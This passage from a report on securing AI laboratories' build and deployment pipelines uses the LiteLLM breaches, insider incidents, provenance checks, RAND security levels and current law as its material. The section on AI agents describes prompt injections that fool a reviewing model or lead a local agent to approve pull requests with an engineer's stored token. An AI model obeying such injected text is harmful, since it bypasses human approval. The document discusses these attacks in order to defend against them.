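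To regain control, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It also assumed that the attacker had all its tokens and keys. Early press reports give a different origin for the stolen tokens because they relied on the company's first-day statement, which LiteLLM later marked as partly inaccurate. In a follow-up on October 30, the company accepted that its hardening after March had not prevented the attack.

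The temporary rule was a mistake, but keeping the old rule might not have prevented the malicious release. Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to relax or remove the office-device requirement. He believes that the attacker used two engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. The old rule would have forced the attacker to make one more visible change, but this would have helped only if someone was watching for such changes. The attacker had already disabled the release repository's restrictions, and LiteLLM discovered the attack only after the malicious release had been public for more than an hour.

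### Accounts, people and hardware keys

LiteLLM's release rule required two engineers, but it checked only that two different accounts had acted, and one attacker controlled both. Requiring a third engineer would not have helped against someone who held three tokens and could use the first to steal more.

An approval that depends on a physical device is harder to forge. A hardware security key is a small device containing a private key that it never releases. To verify an approval, a service sends the device a fresh random value. The holder touches the device, which signs the value, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. A remote attacker may be able to copy files from the holder's laptop, but cannot touch the device to produce a signature.

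Many organisations use such keys only for logging in. That would not have stopped the attacker at LiteLLM, who copied an existing token. The service has to require a signature for the approval itself, and the signed message should identify the exact version and the system that will receive it. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse a genuine approval for different code.

A hardware key usually has no screen, so its holder relies on the computer to show what they are approving. Malware on an engineer's laptop could display a harmless version of a change while sending the key a malicious one to sign. LiteLLM's dedicated office device is a sensible way to reduce this risk if its users do no other work on it, since a computer that is never used to open email or install packages is much harder to infect.

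Anyone who can change the rules on GitHub must also be unable to change the service that checks the signature. The example laboratory controls its own training cluster, so it can configure the cluster to reject any version that lacks signatures from two registered hardware keys. It can keep the list of keys outside GitHub and require two people to change it. A GitHub owner, or a thief with the owner's token, could then merge any change but could not install it on the cluster.

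The main threat to a rule requiring more than one approver is inconvenience. If only one device can approve a release and it is in a locked office, people will look for an exception as soon as they need to publish several fixes in a week. The laboratory could register six keys to six people in different places and accept any two. If it still has to relax the rule, the exception should end automatically after a fixed time, and at least one of the people who approve it should not benefit from it.

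### Insiders at xAI and ByteDance

Hardware keys do little to stop employees from misusing their own access, because those employees have their own keys. AI companies have confirmed few such cases and few details about them.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, published a statement in May 2025 about an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version that replies to users on X. A prompt in this sense is a standing set of written instructions that a model receives before each conversation. According to xAI, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that it already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and that this process had been circumvented. It promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around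 the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub.

xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they avoided review. They may have used an administrator override, or the prompt may have been editable through some route that the review process did not cover. An organisation has to close both. A prompt looks like ordinary text, and a team may store it in a database or a settings page so that it can adjust the wording quickly. But a change to it alters the behaviour of a running product immediately, so it needs the same approval as a change to the code.

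ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. It also said online claims that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The company did not describe the intern's method, so outsiders cannot tell which control would have prevented it.

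Researchers usually run experiments from their own branches, many times a day, without merging anything. In the example laboratory, the approval rule for the deployment branch therefore doesn't cover experiments that engineers submit straight to the training cluster. Requiring two people for every experiment would nearly halt research. The laboratory can instead prevent one person's experiment from altering another's code, data or saved models, and record who ran what. It can reserve approval for changes to the shared software that all the experiments load.

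### Collusion and unread approvals

Two employees who collude can satisfy any rule that requires two people. The rule still helps, because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice and risks exposure by asking. The risk of collusion is higher where employees choose their own reviewers, because two accomplices can then approve all of each other's changes.

Choosing the reviewer at random makes collusion harder. If one of 20 engineers has a single accomplice, the chance of drawing the accomplice from the other 19 is 1/19, or about 5%. But if that engineer can get a new reviewer by closing the pull request and opening it again, the chance of drawing the accomplice at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (18/19)¹⁰, or about 42%. The system should keep the same reviewer for a resubmitted change and record every reassignment. It must also require that reviewer's approval. GitHub can assign reviewers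 automatically, but it normally accepts approval from anyone else with write access.

A randomly chosen reviewer may not understand the code. For specialised parts of the system, the laboratory may have to choose between a reviewer who is independent of the author and one who can recognise a subtle flaw. Where two approvals are practical, it can ask for one from each kind of reviewer.

Colleagues who approve without reading are probably a more common problem than collusion. They let a thief with one stolen account get a change approved without stealing a second. In the earlier example, exactly one account is stolen in 27.2% of years. If a colleague would approve the thief's change unread one time in ten, the risk rises from 6.0% to 6.0% + 0.1 × 27.2%, or 8.7%. Letting two owners override the rule raises the risk by the same amount, because their accounts are a tenth of the 20.

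Requiring more approvers does not necessarily make review more careful, because each may assume that another has read the change closely. The problem is worse with long changes, especially those that include thousands of generated lines, such as those in a lock file. A hostile package version is easy to hide in those lines, and a reviewer who scrolls past it still approves it with the rest of the change.

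Reviewers are more likely to read changes carefully if the laboratory keeps them small and puts updates to outside packages in separate pull requests. An automatic summary can show the reviewer whether a change affects a workflow, a permission or an outgoing connection. The laboratory can also test the process by occasionally submitting a harmless change with an obvious security flaw and counting how often reviewers notice. Managers should use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals, or engineers will learn to spot the tests instead of the flaws. All of this lengthens reviews, and engineers will want more exceptions the longer they have to wait.

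### AI agents as authors and approvers

When an AI agent writes code, it is less clear how many people have agreed to a change. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to write a fix, the agent opens a pull request from its own account, and the engineer approves it. Two accounts were involved but only one person, so a thief with the engineer's account could get a change approved the same way.

An approval rule should therefore count the agent and the person directing it as one party. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it barred developers from approving pull requests they had requested from the agent. The laboratory needs a similar rule for every agent it uses. It also needs a record of who gave each agent its task, since it cannot otherwise tell which engineer to exclude from approving the change.

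Each agent should have its own account with narrow permissions. The agents on LiteLLM's platform needed only to propose changes, but they held a token that could override every rule in the organisation. If an agent uses an engineer's account, nobody can later tell from the records which of them made a change.

There is a reasonable case for letting an AI model approve changes. It can read every line of a long pull request at any hour, and it does not approve a friend's work as a favour. If agents write more code than people can read, human approval may become a formality, and a model that examines each change could catch more than a tired engineer would.

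A model's approval is not independent in the way a two-person approval rule requires. The code under review may contain a prompt injection, such as a comment saying that the change is safe. If the same model wrote the code, it may miss its own mistakes when reviewing it. Two copies of the model are not independent of each other either, because a prompt injection that works on one will probably work on the other. Anyone who can edit the reviewing model's instructions can influence all of its decisions, so one engineer with that access could get any change approved.

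The laboratory can get most of the benefit of model review by letting a model block a change but not supply a required approval. If an attacker gets a malicious change past the model, the change still needs the same human approvals. If the model wrongly blocks a change, an engineer loses some time and a second person can override the block. For low-risk material such as documentation, the laboratory might accept a model's approval in place of a person's. Tests that run in a job with secrets are not low-risk, nor are files that contain instructions for other agents.

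The laboratory could also allow automated approval by accident. In 2021 researchers at Cider Security showed that a GitHub workflow could approve a pull request using the temporary token issued to its job. An engineer could write a change, have a workflow approve it and merge it without involving anyone else. GitHub has since added a setting that prevents workflows from approving pull requests, and the laboratory should keep that protection on.

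An agent on an engineer's own computer presents a similar problem. If the engineer has logged in to GitHub's command-line program there, the agent may be able to use the stored token to approve pull requests in the engineer's name. An injected instruction in a web page or bug report could cause it to do this, and GitHub would record the approval as an ordinary human one. To prevent this, the laboratory can run agents in a separate environment without the engineer's token. For deployments to the cluster, requiring the engineer to touch a hardware key also helps, because an agent can request a signature but cannot touch the key. The engineer still has to read the request before touching it.

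## Checking that what runs is what was approved

Merge approval rules control what enters the deployment branch, but software can reach the example laboratory's training cluster by other routes. An administrator might install a build from a laptop during an outage and forget to replace it. Anyone who steals the deployment credential can install anything, and someone who can alter the pipeline can make it build from a different repository. Google's *Deploy only what you trust* gives more ordinary examples, such as a developer who accidentally deploys a test version to production, or someone in a hurry who skips the tests.

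All of these work because the cluster checks only who is deploying. To close the gap, it also has to check the software being deployed.

### From build to cluster

The check relies on provenance, the signed record of where a piece of software came from. In the laboratory it would work like this:

1. An engineer merges an approved change, and GitHub starts the deployment pipeline.
2. A worker builds the software, packages it as a container image and calculates the image's checksum.
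3. The build service writes a record of the checksum, the source repository, the commit and the workflow that ran.
4. The service signs the record with a key that the job cannot reach.
5. The pipeline stores the image and the record, and asks the cluster to run the image.
6. The cluster checks the record's signature, confirms that the checksum matches the image and compares the other fields with a rule that the laboratory has written.
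7. If anything is missing or different, the cluster refuses to start the image, even if the request came with a valid credential.

The third and fourth steps must be outside the job's control. If the job could write or sign its own record, a malicious package running in it could record any file as built from the approved repository and commit.

The last two steps are called an admission check. For the laboratory, whose code is in example-lab/training, the rule might be:

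| Field | Required value | What the cluster would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The build service | A record that an attacker wrote |
| Checksum | That of the image about to start | An image that someone replaced after the build |
| Source repository | example-lab/training, exactly | A build from a copy or a lookalike |
| Commit | One on the deployment branch | A build from an unreviewed branch |
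| Workflow | The deployment workflow on that branch | A build by some other workflow |

A rule that requires only a valid signature is much weaker than one that also specifies the expected workflow. Many projects, including LiteLLM, now sign without a stored key. Instead, a signing service checks the job's identity token and issues a certificate that names the workflow and expires within minutes. Anyone can get such a certificate for their own workflow, so a rule that doesn't specify which workflow to expect will accept a stranger's signature.

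The cluster should also identify the image by its checksum, because a label such as "latest" can be moved to another image between the check and the download.

The laboratory has to decide whether the cluster admits or refuses all deployments when the checking service is down. Admitting them lets an attacker bypass the check by crashing the service, while refusing them means that a fault in the service stops all deployments. For a cluster with access to model weights, refusal is the better default, with an emergency procedure that takes two people to start.

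Admission checks cover only software that someone starts through the cluster's scheduler. An administrator who logs in to a machine can bypass them by running a program there directly, and anyone who can edit the admission rule can admit whatever they want. Administrator logins and permission to edit the rule therefore need as much protection as the deployment branch.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open specification that grades how far someone can trust a build and its source. Version 1.2 has separate levels for each. SLSA's *Build* sets out the build levels:

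| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

At level 3, the platform must keep the signing key away from the build steps and stop one build from influencing another, including through a shared cache. Ultralytics' real workflow built its malicious releases using a poisoned cache, so signed provenance at level 2 would have described them accurately without revealing the malware.

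On GitHub, a workflow that produces signed provenance normally reaches level 2. A team can reach level 3 by moving the build into a shared workflow that the repository using it cannot alter.

The source levels describe how an organisation controls changes to its code:

| Source level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code is in a version control system |
| 2 | The system preserves the branch's history and records how each revision came about |
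| 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's technical rules for the branch |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

SLSA requires two-party review only at source level 4, and no build level includes it. A build platform at level 3 can therefore produce correct provenance for code that one person wrote and nobody else reviewed. The laboratory should require build level 3 and source level 4 for anything that runs with access to weights. SLSA reorganised levels 2 and 3 while drafting version 1.2, so descriptions based on the first draft may differ.

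Before version 1.0, SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4 that mixed source and build requirements, so a supplier's old claim of "SLSA 3" does not show which current levels it meets.

A cluster can rely on a separate verifier to check the detailed records. SLSA also defines a summary for this, a signed statement from the verifier of the level the records support. Shopify built a comparable service called Voucher. Each build pipeline sends Voucher the location of its new image, and Voucher signs the image if it passes the required checks. One check confirms that the image came from a repository that Shopify owns. Relying on a verifier keeps the cluster's rule simple, but anyone who steals the verifier's key can get any image admitted.

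### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a system of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg, for years. It is the admission check for Borg, the software that schedules jobs across Google's data centres. Google says it launches more than 4 billion containers a week. Google (2019), published that December, was the first paper on the check. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the system as of May 2024, says the system's key concepts later went into SLSA.

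Every service on Borg runs under an identity, which it uses to request data from other services. The service's owners write a policy on which code and settings may run under that identity, and a change to the policy needs review like any other code change. The default policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the image to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the main repository, which generally means that someone other than the author has reviewed it.
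- The settings for the deployment have gone through the same review.

The third requirement is needed because checking images alone would not stop someone from starting a reviewed program with a setting that turns off its access controls.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, the controller issues the cryptographic credentials that prove the service's identity. If it fails, the job doesn't start, even if the submitter had the right to deploy. A program started another way should therefore lack the credentials it needs to read user data.

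At least once a day, a second process re-examines jobs that may still be running. It notifies the owners of any that no longer meet an updated policy or that entered through the emergency procedure. It does not stop the jobs, so someone has to act on the notice.

In an emergency, a developer can skip the check with a special flag and a written justification. The system keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code and alerts both the service's owners and Google's central security team. Always alerting a second team can somewhat deter an attacker who wants to avoid notice, as the LiteLLM attacker did, but the unreviewed code is already running when the alert arrives.

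Google allows wider exceptions for jobs without sensitive data, and these jobs can run with the check switched off. It also exempts some work that does not suit review before deployment, and its first example is iterative development of machine-learning code. Google does not describe the "alternative controls" it uses there, which are what an AI laboratory would most like to copy.

The example laboratory could use the link between identity and policy to let researchers run unreviewed experiments under an identity that can read training data and write to their own storage, but cannot read finished weights. Only jobs whose code came from the deployment branch would receive the identity that can read those weights. Researchers could still experiment freely, except on finished models. That exception will be unpopular because fine-tuning and evaluation both start from finished weights.

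Google is describing its own system and gives no figures for blocked attacks or mistaken refusals, but its account does show that an admission check can work at very large scale. Google says adoption was easier partly because most teams already used a single repository, build system and deployment system. A laboratory with several of each would probably find adoption harder.

### Finding and reversing changes made by hand

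An admission check examines programs, but an attacker can also change the cloud settings around the cluster, for example by opening a network route or adding permissions to a cloud role. Infrastructure as code helps detect these changes because the approved files describe what should exist. A program reads the actual settings from the cloud provider, compares them with the files and lists the differences, which engineers call drift. It can then reapply the files to restore the approved settings, as OpenAI's pipelines do.

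If the laboratory compares its settings with the approved ones every six hours, a change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for three hours on average. At 100 megabytes a second, that is long enough to copy about a terabyte through a route that should have been closed. The cloud account's activity log can reveal the change within minutes, so the laboratory should use the log for alerts and rely on the regular comparison to catch what the alerts miss.

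Common tools have gaps that their users may not expect. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, compares only the objects it manages. If an attacker widens a role that Terraform created, the next comparison will show the change, but it won't show a new role that the attacker created by hand. The wfx-loot attacker made both kinds of change. To find objects created outside Terraform, the laboratory needs a complete inventory of the account, with an explanation for every object that the Terraform files do not describe.

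Argo CD, which syncs Kubernetes clusters with a repository, reports manual changes to a cluster by default but reverses them only if a team turns on automatic repair.

Automatic repair can undo a fix that an engineer made by hand during an outage, perhaps within minutes. The laboratory needs a way to pause repair for one part of the system until someone merges the fix, and each pause should have an expiry time. Repair can also destroy evidence, so the tool should save the altered settings and raise an alert before it restores the approved ones. If an attacker gets a change merged into the files, the tool will install the attacker's settings and undo any manual correction.

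### Testing the method on LiteLLM's two bad releases

LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 are a useful test because one bypassed the release pipeline and the other went through it.

In March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found that nobody had pushed malicious code to its main branch. The release pipeline had not built either version, so the attackers could not have produced a record of such a build. A rule requiring that record would have blocked both versions.

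However, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. A user who required provenance from every package that March would probably have had to exempt LiteLLM to install it, and the exemption would have allowed the malicious versions too. The check works only if the project already produces provenance for its legitimate releases, as Ultralytics did before attackers used its old upload token.

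After March, Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify a LiteLLM release even if someone had stolen the project's publishing credentials. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the company began signing its container images, made their version tags immutable and moved releases into a separate repository.

In October the attacker made that repository's pipeline take its code from elsewhere, and the pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0 as usual. A user who checked the image's signature against LiteLLM's public key would have found it valid. IT-Administrator reports that the official source tag for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so reading the public code would not have revealed it either.

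According to Help Net Security, the build record for the container image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real project is BerriAI/litellm. An exact comparison would detect the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook.

| Rule | March packages | October container image |
|---|---|---|
| The release has a valid signature from the project's pipeline | Fails | Passes |
| The recorded source is exactly BerriAI/litellm | Fails, as there is no record | Fails |
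| Two people approved the pipeline definition that ran | Fails, as no pipeline ran | Fails, if a trustworthy record of approvals exists |

The second rule would have stopped this attacker, but perhaps not a more careful one. Help Net Security reports that the release workflow, which the attacker controlled, recorded the source. If the workflow itself supplied the source's name, the attacker could have written the correct one. A build service can attest to the repository and commit that contain the workflow, since it reads those itself. In October, these would have been LiteLLM's genuine release repository and a commit the attacker had pushed to it.

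This is why the third rule matters. The attacker had disabled LiteLLM's approval restrictions, so the commit had no legitimate approval. It should therefore have had no SLSA level 4 source record, provided that the owner could not control the system issuing such records.

Records kept outside the pipeline also help investigators. Help Net Security, drawing on LiteLLM's first-day statement, reports that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow's records; the image's build record survived.

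### Who would have to enforce the source rule

LiteLLM could have checked the source before publishing. But if the check had been another step in its GitHub pipeline, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it. The check would have had to run on a separate system that had its own administrators and was the only one allowed to publish.

PyPI could reject packages for all their users, and it already rejects some uploads. Since July 2026 it has rejected files added to a release more than 14 days after the release first appeared, so an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to an old version. For provenance, it has so far only issued warnings. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes notices on a project's page when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, or when a project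 stops providing signed records.

Caution is reasonable because projects often change their names or move their code, and a strict block would stop their legitimate releases. But the new notices appear on a web page, so they don't affect pipelines that install packages automatically. They might also have missed the October release, since the attacker altered LiteLLM's existing workflow in its usual release repository. To catch that, PyPI would need a record of which source repository the release pipeline was supposed to use.

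Only the organisations that install the software can run checks that an attacker inside LiteLLM cannot switch off. The example laboratory could enforce the source rule on container images in its cluster and on Python packages in its internal store. An engineer would record the expected source and release workflow for each important supplier, and a second person would approve any changes.

The laboratory could not do this for every package, because many have no provenance. For the rest, it could refuse any release that lacks provenance if the previous release had it, and hold any release whose source has changed until someone confirms the change with the project. The public evidence about October concerns the container image. The rule would also have caught the PyPI packages only if their records contained the same false source.

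### Signed model weights

The same method can protect a model's weights between training and use. A large model is usually split across many files, so a signing tool calculates a checksum for each file and signs the complete list. The machine that loads the model recalculates the checksums and refuses to load it if any file is altered, missing or extra. Recalculating the checksums for a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, or about one minute if 16 processes share the work and the storage can keep up.

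A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the training was sound. If someone had poisoned the training data or sabotaged the run, as ByteDance's intern did, the laboratory would sign the damaged model as readily as a good one. A provenance record can add the code commit and dataset checksums, which help investigators trace a problem to its origin. But an outsider usually cannot confirm the record by repeating the training, because it is expensive and large GPU runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice.

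## What standards, laws and AI developers' commitments require

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary. Government agencies recommend them, and some AI developers have publicly committed to a few. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to secure them, and California law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their model weights. Neither law specifies how many people must approve a merge or which pipeline jobs may access secrets.

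### RAND's five security levels

Developers and policymakers often use the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, to measure protection. RAND drew on published attacks and interviews with more than 30 experts, including senior security staff at AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below and includes all the measures from lower levels.

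| Level | Attacker it should stop | Code changes and builds | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Check a program's reputation before adopting it | Give staff only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Follow the US government's framework for secure software development | Outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two people approve sensitive code, with no way around the rule | Background checks and a programme to detect insider threats |
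| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A delay of at least 24 hours for changes to code that handles weights, and SLSA level 3 for all software | A stricter programme, with occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Software built internally or by an extremely reliable source | Nobody works with the system alone |

SL2 already affects pipelines, because RAND counts any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as sensitive. In the example laboratory, that would include the deployment workflow. An engineer would have to confirm each change to it with a hardware key, unless they had used the key within the last minute or so, and the system would record the change in a log that nobody could edit. The owner's token stolen from LiteLLM would not have met the hardware-key requirement, because it worked without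 a second factor.

SL3's requirement is stricter than most merge rules. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the two-person rule, whether through a "force submit" feature, another route to the files or a known flaw. A GitHub owner can suspend a merge rule, so the laboratory could not meet SL3 with GitHub's settings alone. It would also need a check that owners cannot change, such as a cluster that accepts only software approved with two hardware keys.

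For SL3, RAND also suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Anyone who can change a job that reads the weights should count toward these limits, so a laboratory that counts only the people on its storage access list could easily exceed them without noticing.

The 24-hour delay at SL4 is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The October attacker at LiteLLM had three identities, so a delay might have given a colleague time to object, provided the attacker could not use the owner's stolen token to switch it off.

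RAND warns that SLSA level 3 is "far from a guarantee" because it concerns how software was built and does not rule out source-code tampering or malicious code from the supplier. It also does not cover a program's dependencies, so a developer has to verify those separately. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies. A laboratory aiming for SL4 would therefore have to put great effort into securing these platforms or build its own.

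RAND lists CI/CD infrastructure among the targets of supply-chain attacks, but its benchmarks have no separate category for pipelines, so a security team has to assemble the relevant measures from the sections on access, software and suppliers. The levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage of the kind ByteDance's intern committed, although some of the same measures would make sabotage harder.

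RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The SL4 measures are carefully considered, but nobody has shown that implementing all of them stops the attackers they are meant for.

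A thief may benefit from a pipeline without stealing the weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which are in source code. Almost every test job has to read source code, so a job without access to the weights can still leak valuable research. Limiting test jobs' outgoing connections can make such leaks harder, but keeping secrets out of the jobs does not prevent them.

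### A draft standard for the highest level

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new hardware.

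The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts model development and training on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, systems that directly handle the model weights run in smaller "weight enclaves", where only explicitly permitted code can run and all code must be tested and signed before deployment. Two people must authorise critical operations involving the protected models.

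A pipeline for such an enclave could not download packages from a public index while running. Staff would have to bring in every package beforehand. This would have kept a poisoned release like LiteLLM's from reaching the enclave automatically, but it would also slow urgent fixes. AI models would run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider network.

Thiergart and colleagues worked with security staff from AI companies and thank people at Anthropic and OpenAI by name, but note that acknowledgement does not imply endorsement. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. Vetting matters for approval rules because requiring two approvers offers little protection if a foreign intelligence service has recruited both.

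### Government guidance on pipelines

On June 28, 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advice on defending CI/CD environments. The advice covers software pipelines in general, not AI specifically. The agencies "encourage" organisations to use it (CISA, 2023), so it creates no legal duty.

The recommendations from NSA and CISA cover many of the weaknesses that attackers later exploited:

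| Recommendation | Attack it would make harder | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use as few long-term credentials as possible | Use of a stolen key months later | Malicious code can use a short-lived credential before it expires |
| Sign the pipeline configuration and verify the signature | A workflow planted on a new branch | Scripts and tests that the configuration calls |
| Require two people for all code updates | A merge by one stolen account | Jobs that run before the merge |
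| Give pipelines and users the least access they need | Theft of unrelated secrets from a scanning job | Secrets that the compromised job does need |

Signing the configuration is the least common of these measures, but it would help against campaigns such as Gheist. If a worker ran only workflows signed with a key the attacker did not have, a stolen GitHub token would not be enough to start a new workflow. The laboratory would have to check the signature outside the workflow, because an attacker could delete a check inside it.

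According to SecurityWeek, the agencies also recommend segmenting the network, scanning for vulnerabilities within the pipeline and keeping an inventory of software components. Since the Trivy attack, the advice on scanning should also specify that the scanner runs in a job without secrets. Of the three threat scenarios in the advice, one involves stolen developer credentials and two involve a compromised supply chain (SiliconANGLE, 2023). None starts with a malicious employee, although the two-person rule also helps against that threat.

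In February 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-204D, which gives more detailed guidance on building supply-chain security into CI/CD pipelines and puts more weight on evidence. A build should produce signed records of its environment, process, materials and output, and the deployment stage should check that software came from a secure build. This deployment check is similar to the admission check described for the example laboratory.

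NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. It still shapes what auditors and customers ask for, because other frameworks build on it. For example, RAND's SL2 includes NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the draft SL5 standard extends NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

### What AI developers promise

Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. When it activated them in May 2025, it said they included more than 100 security controls, such as two-party authorisation for access to model weights, stricter change management, and an allowlist of programs that can run on staff computers. The measures were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated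 insiders, so it offered less protection against employees than RAND's SL3.

The commitment behind these measures has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and as a result the policy's strongest security language is a recommendation. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

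| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 |
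| Could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | Report on the model's behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Internal barriers and code review that limit chances for sabotage |
| Automates AI research | Log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats, including from insiders | Roughly SL4, plus controls that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |

Neither column mentions build pipelines. The plan to log all critical development work is the closest to a pipeline control, and it could help reveal an administrator who suspends a merge rule. But a log does not stop a hostile deployment. Anthropic also describes the goals in its roadmap, including plans like this one, as public targets rather than hard commitments.

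Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must describe the safeguards in place and any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one, from those in the previous report. If Anthropic had promised a two-person rule for releases in one report, it would probably have to disclose a week-long exception like LiteLLM's in the next, but if it had promised only "strong access controls", the public might never learn of the exception.

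Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security generally in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Read literally, SL4 includes the two-person rule without a bypass and the 24-hour delay. But a developer that promises to be "roughly" or "generally" in line with a level can leave out either measure and still claim to have met its commitment.

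OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards, including security controls, before the company releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". In an undated statement on its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises to keep investing in protection against insider threats and supply-chain attacks, and says that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. The statement does not mention pipelines, code changes or approval by more than one person. OpenAI's June 2024 description of its research infrastructure was more specific on all three, and its August 2026 isolation rules are more specific about untrusted code. Both documents describe the company's own practice, which it can change.

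### Duties under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Act does not list which controls count as adequate, so providers have to justify their own choices.

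The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The code's measures include restricting access to unreleased weights, reviewing the software that can reach them, checking the backgrounds of people with access, and obtaining independent security reviews. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

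These duties probably cover a pipeline that can reach weights, even where the wording refers only to access to the weights. If the example laboratory's deployment job can read a finished model, anyone who can change that job has access to the model, and the job is part of the software that needs review. If the deployment role cannot read weights, the case for applying the duties is weaker, although an attacker who controls software on the cluster may still reach the weights. A regulator would have to argue from the general duty, because it could not cite a rule on merge approval.

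California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must follow it and not make materially false statements about doing so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

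SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary pipeline control into a legal duty. A company that writes "two people approve every change to code that can read weights" into its framework must follow that rule. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, since a specific promise is easier to break. The law also lets a company redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, and it does not require an outside audit. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy does not list all of its legal commitments.

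With 20 engineers, the example laboratory is probably far too small for either regime to apply. It is more likely to be bound by its contracts. For instance, a large customer, or an AI company that shares confidential models with it, might demand particular controls and the right to check them.

### What an audit can show

An auditor can easily confirm that a protection rule was on at the time of inspection by reading the deployment branch's settings and recording that it required two approvals and did not let administrators skip them. The settings don't show whether the rule applied at other times. An auditor who inspected LiteLLM's release rule at the start of October would have learned nothing about the exception the company made later that month.

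Evidence is stronger when it covers a longer period. In SOC 2, a common type of security audit, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. Auditors often test only a sample of cases, so they are likely to miss a rare attack.

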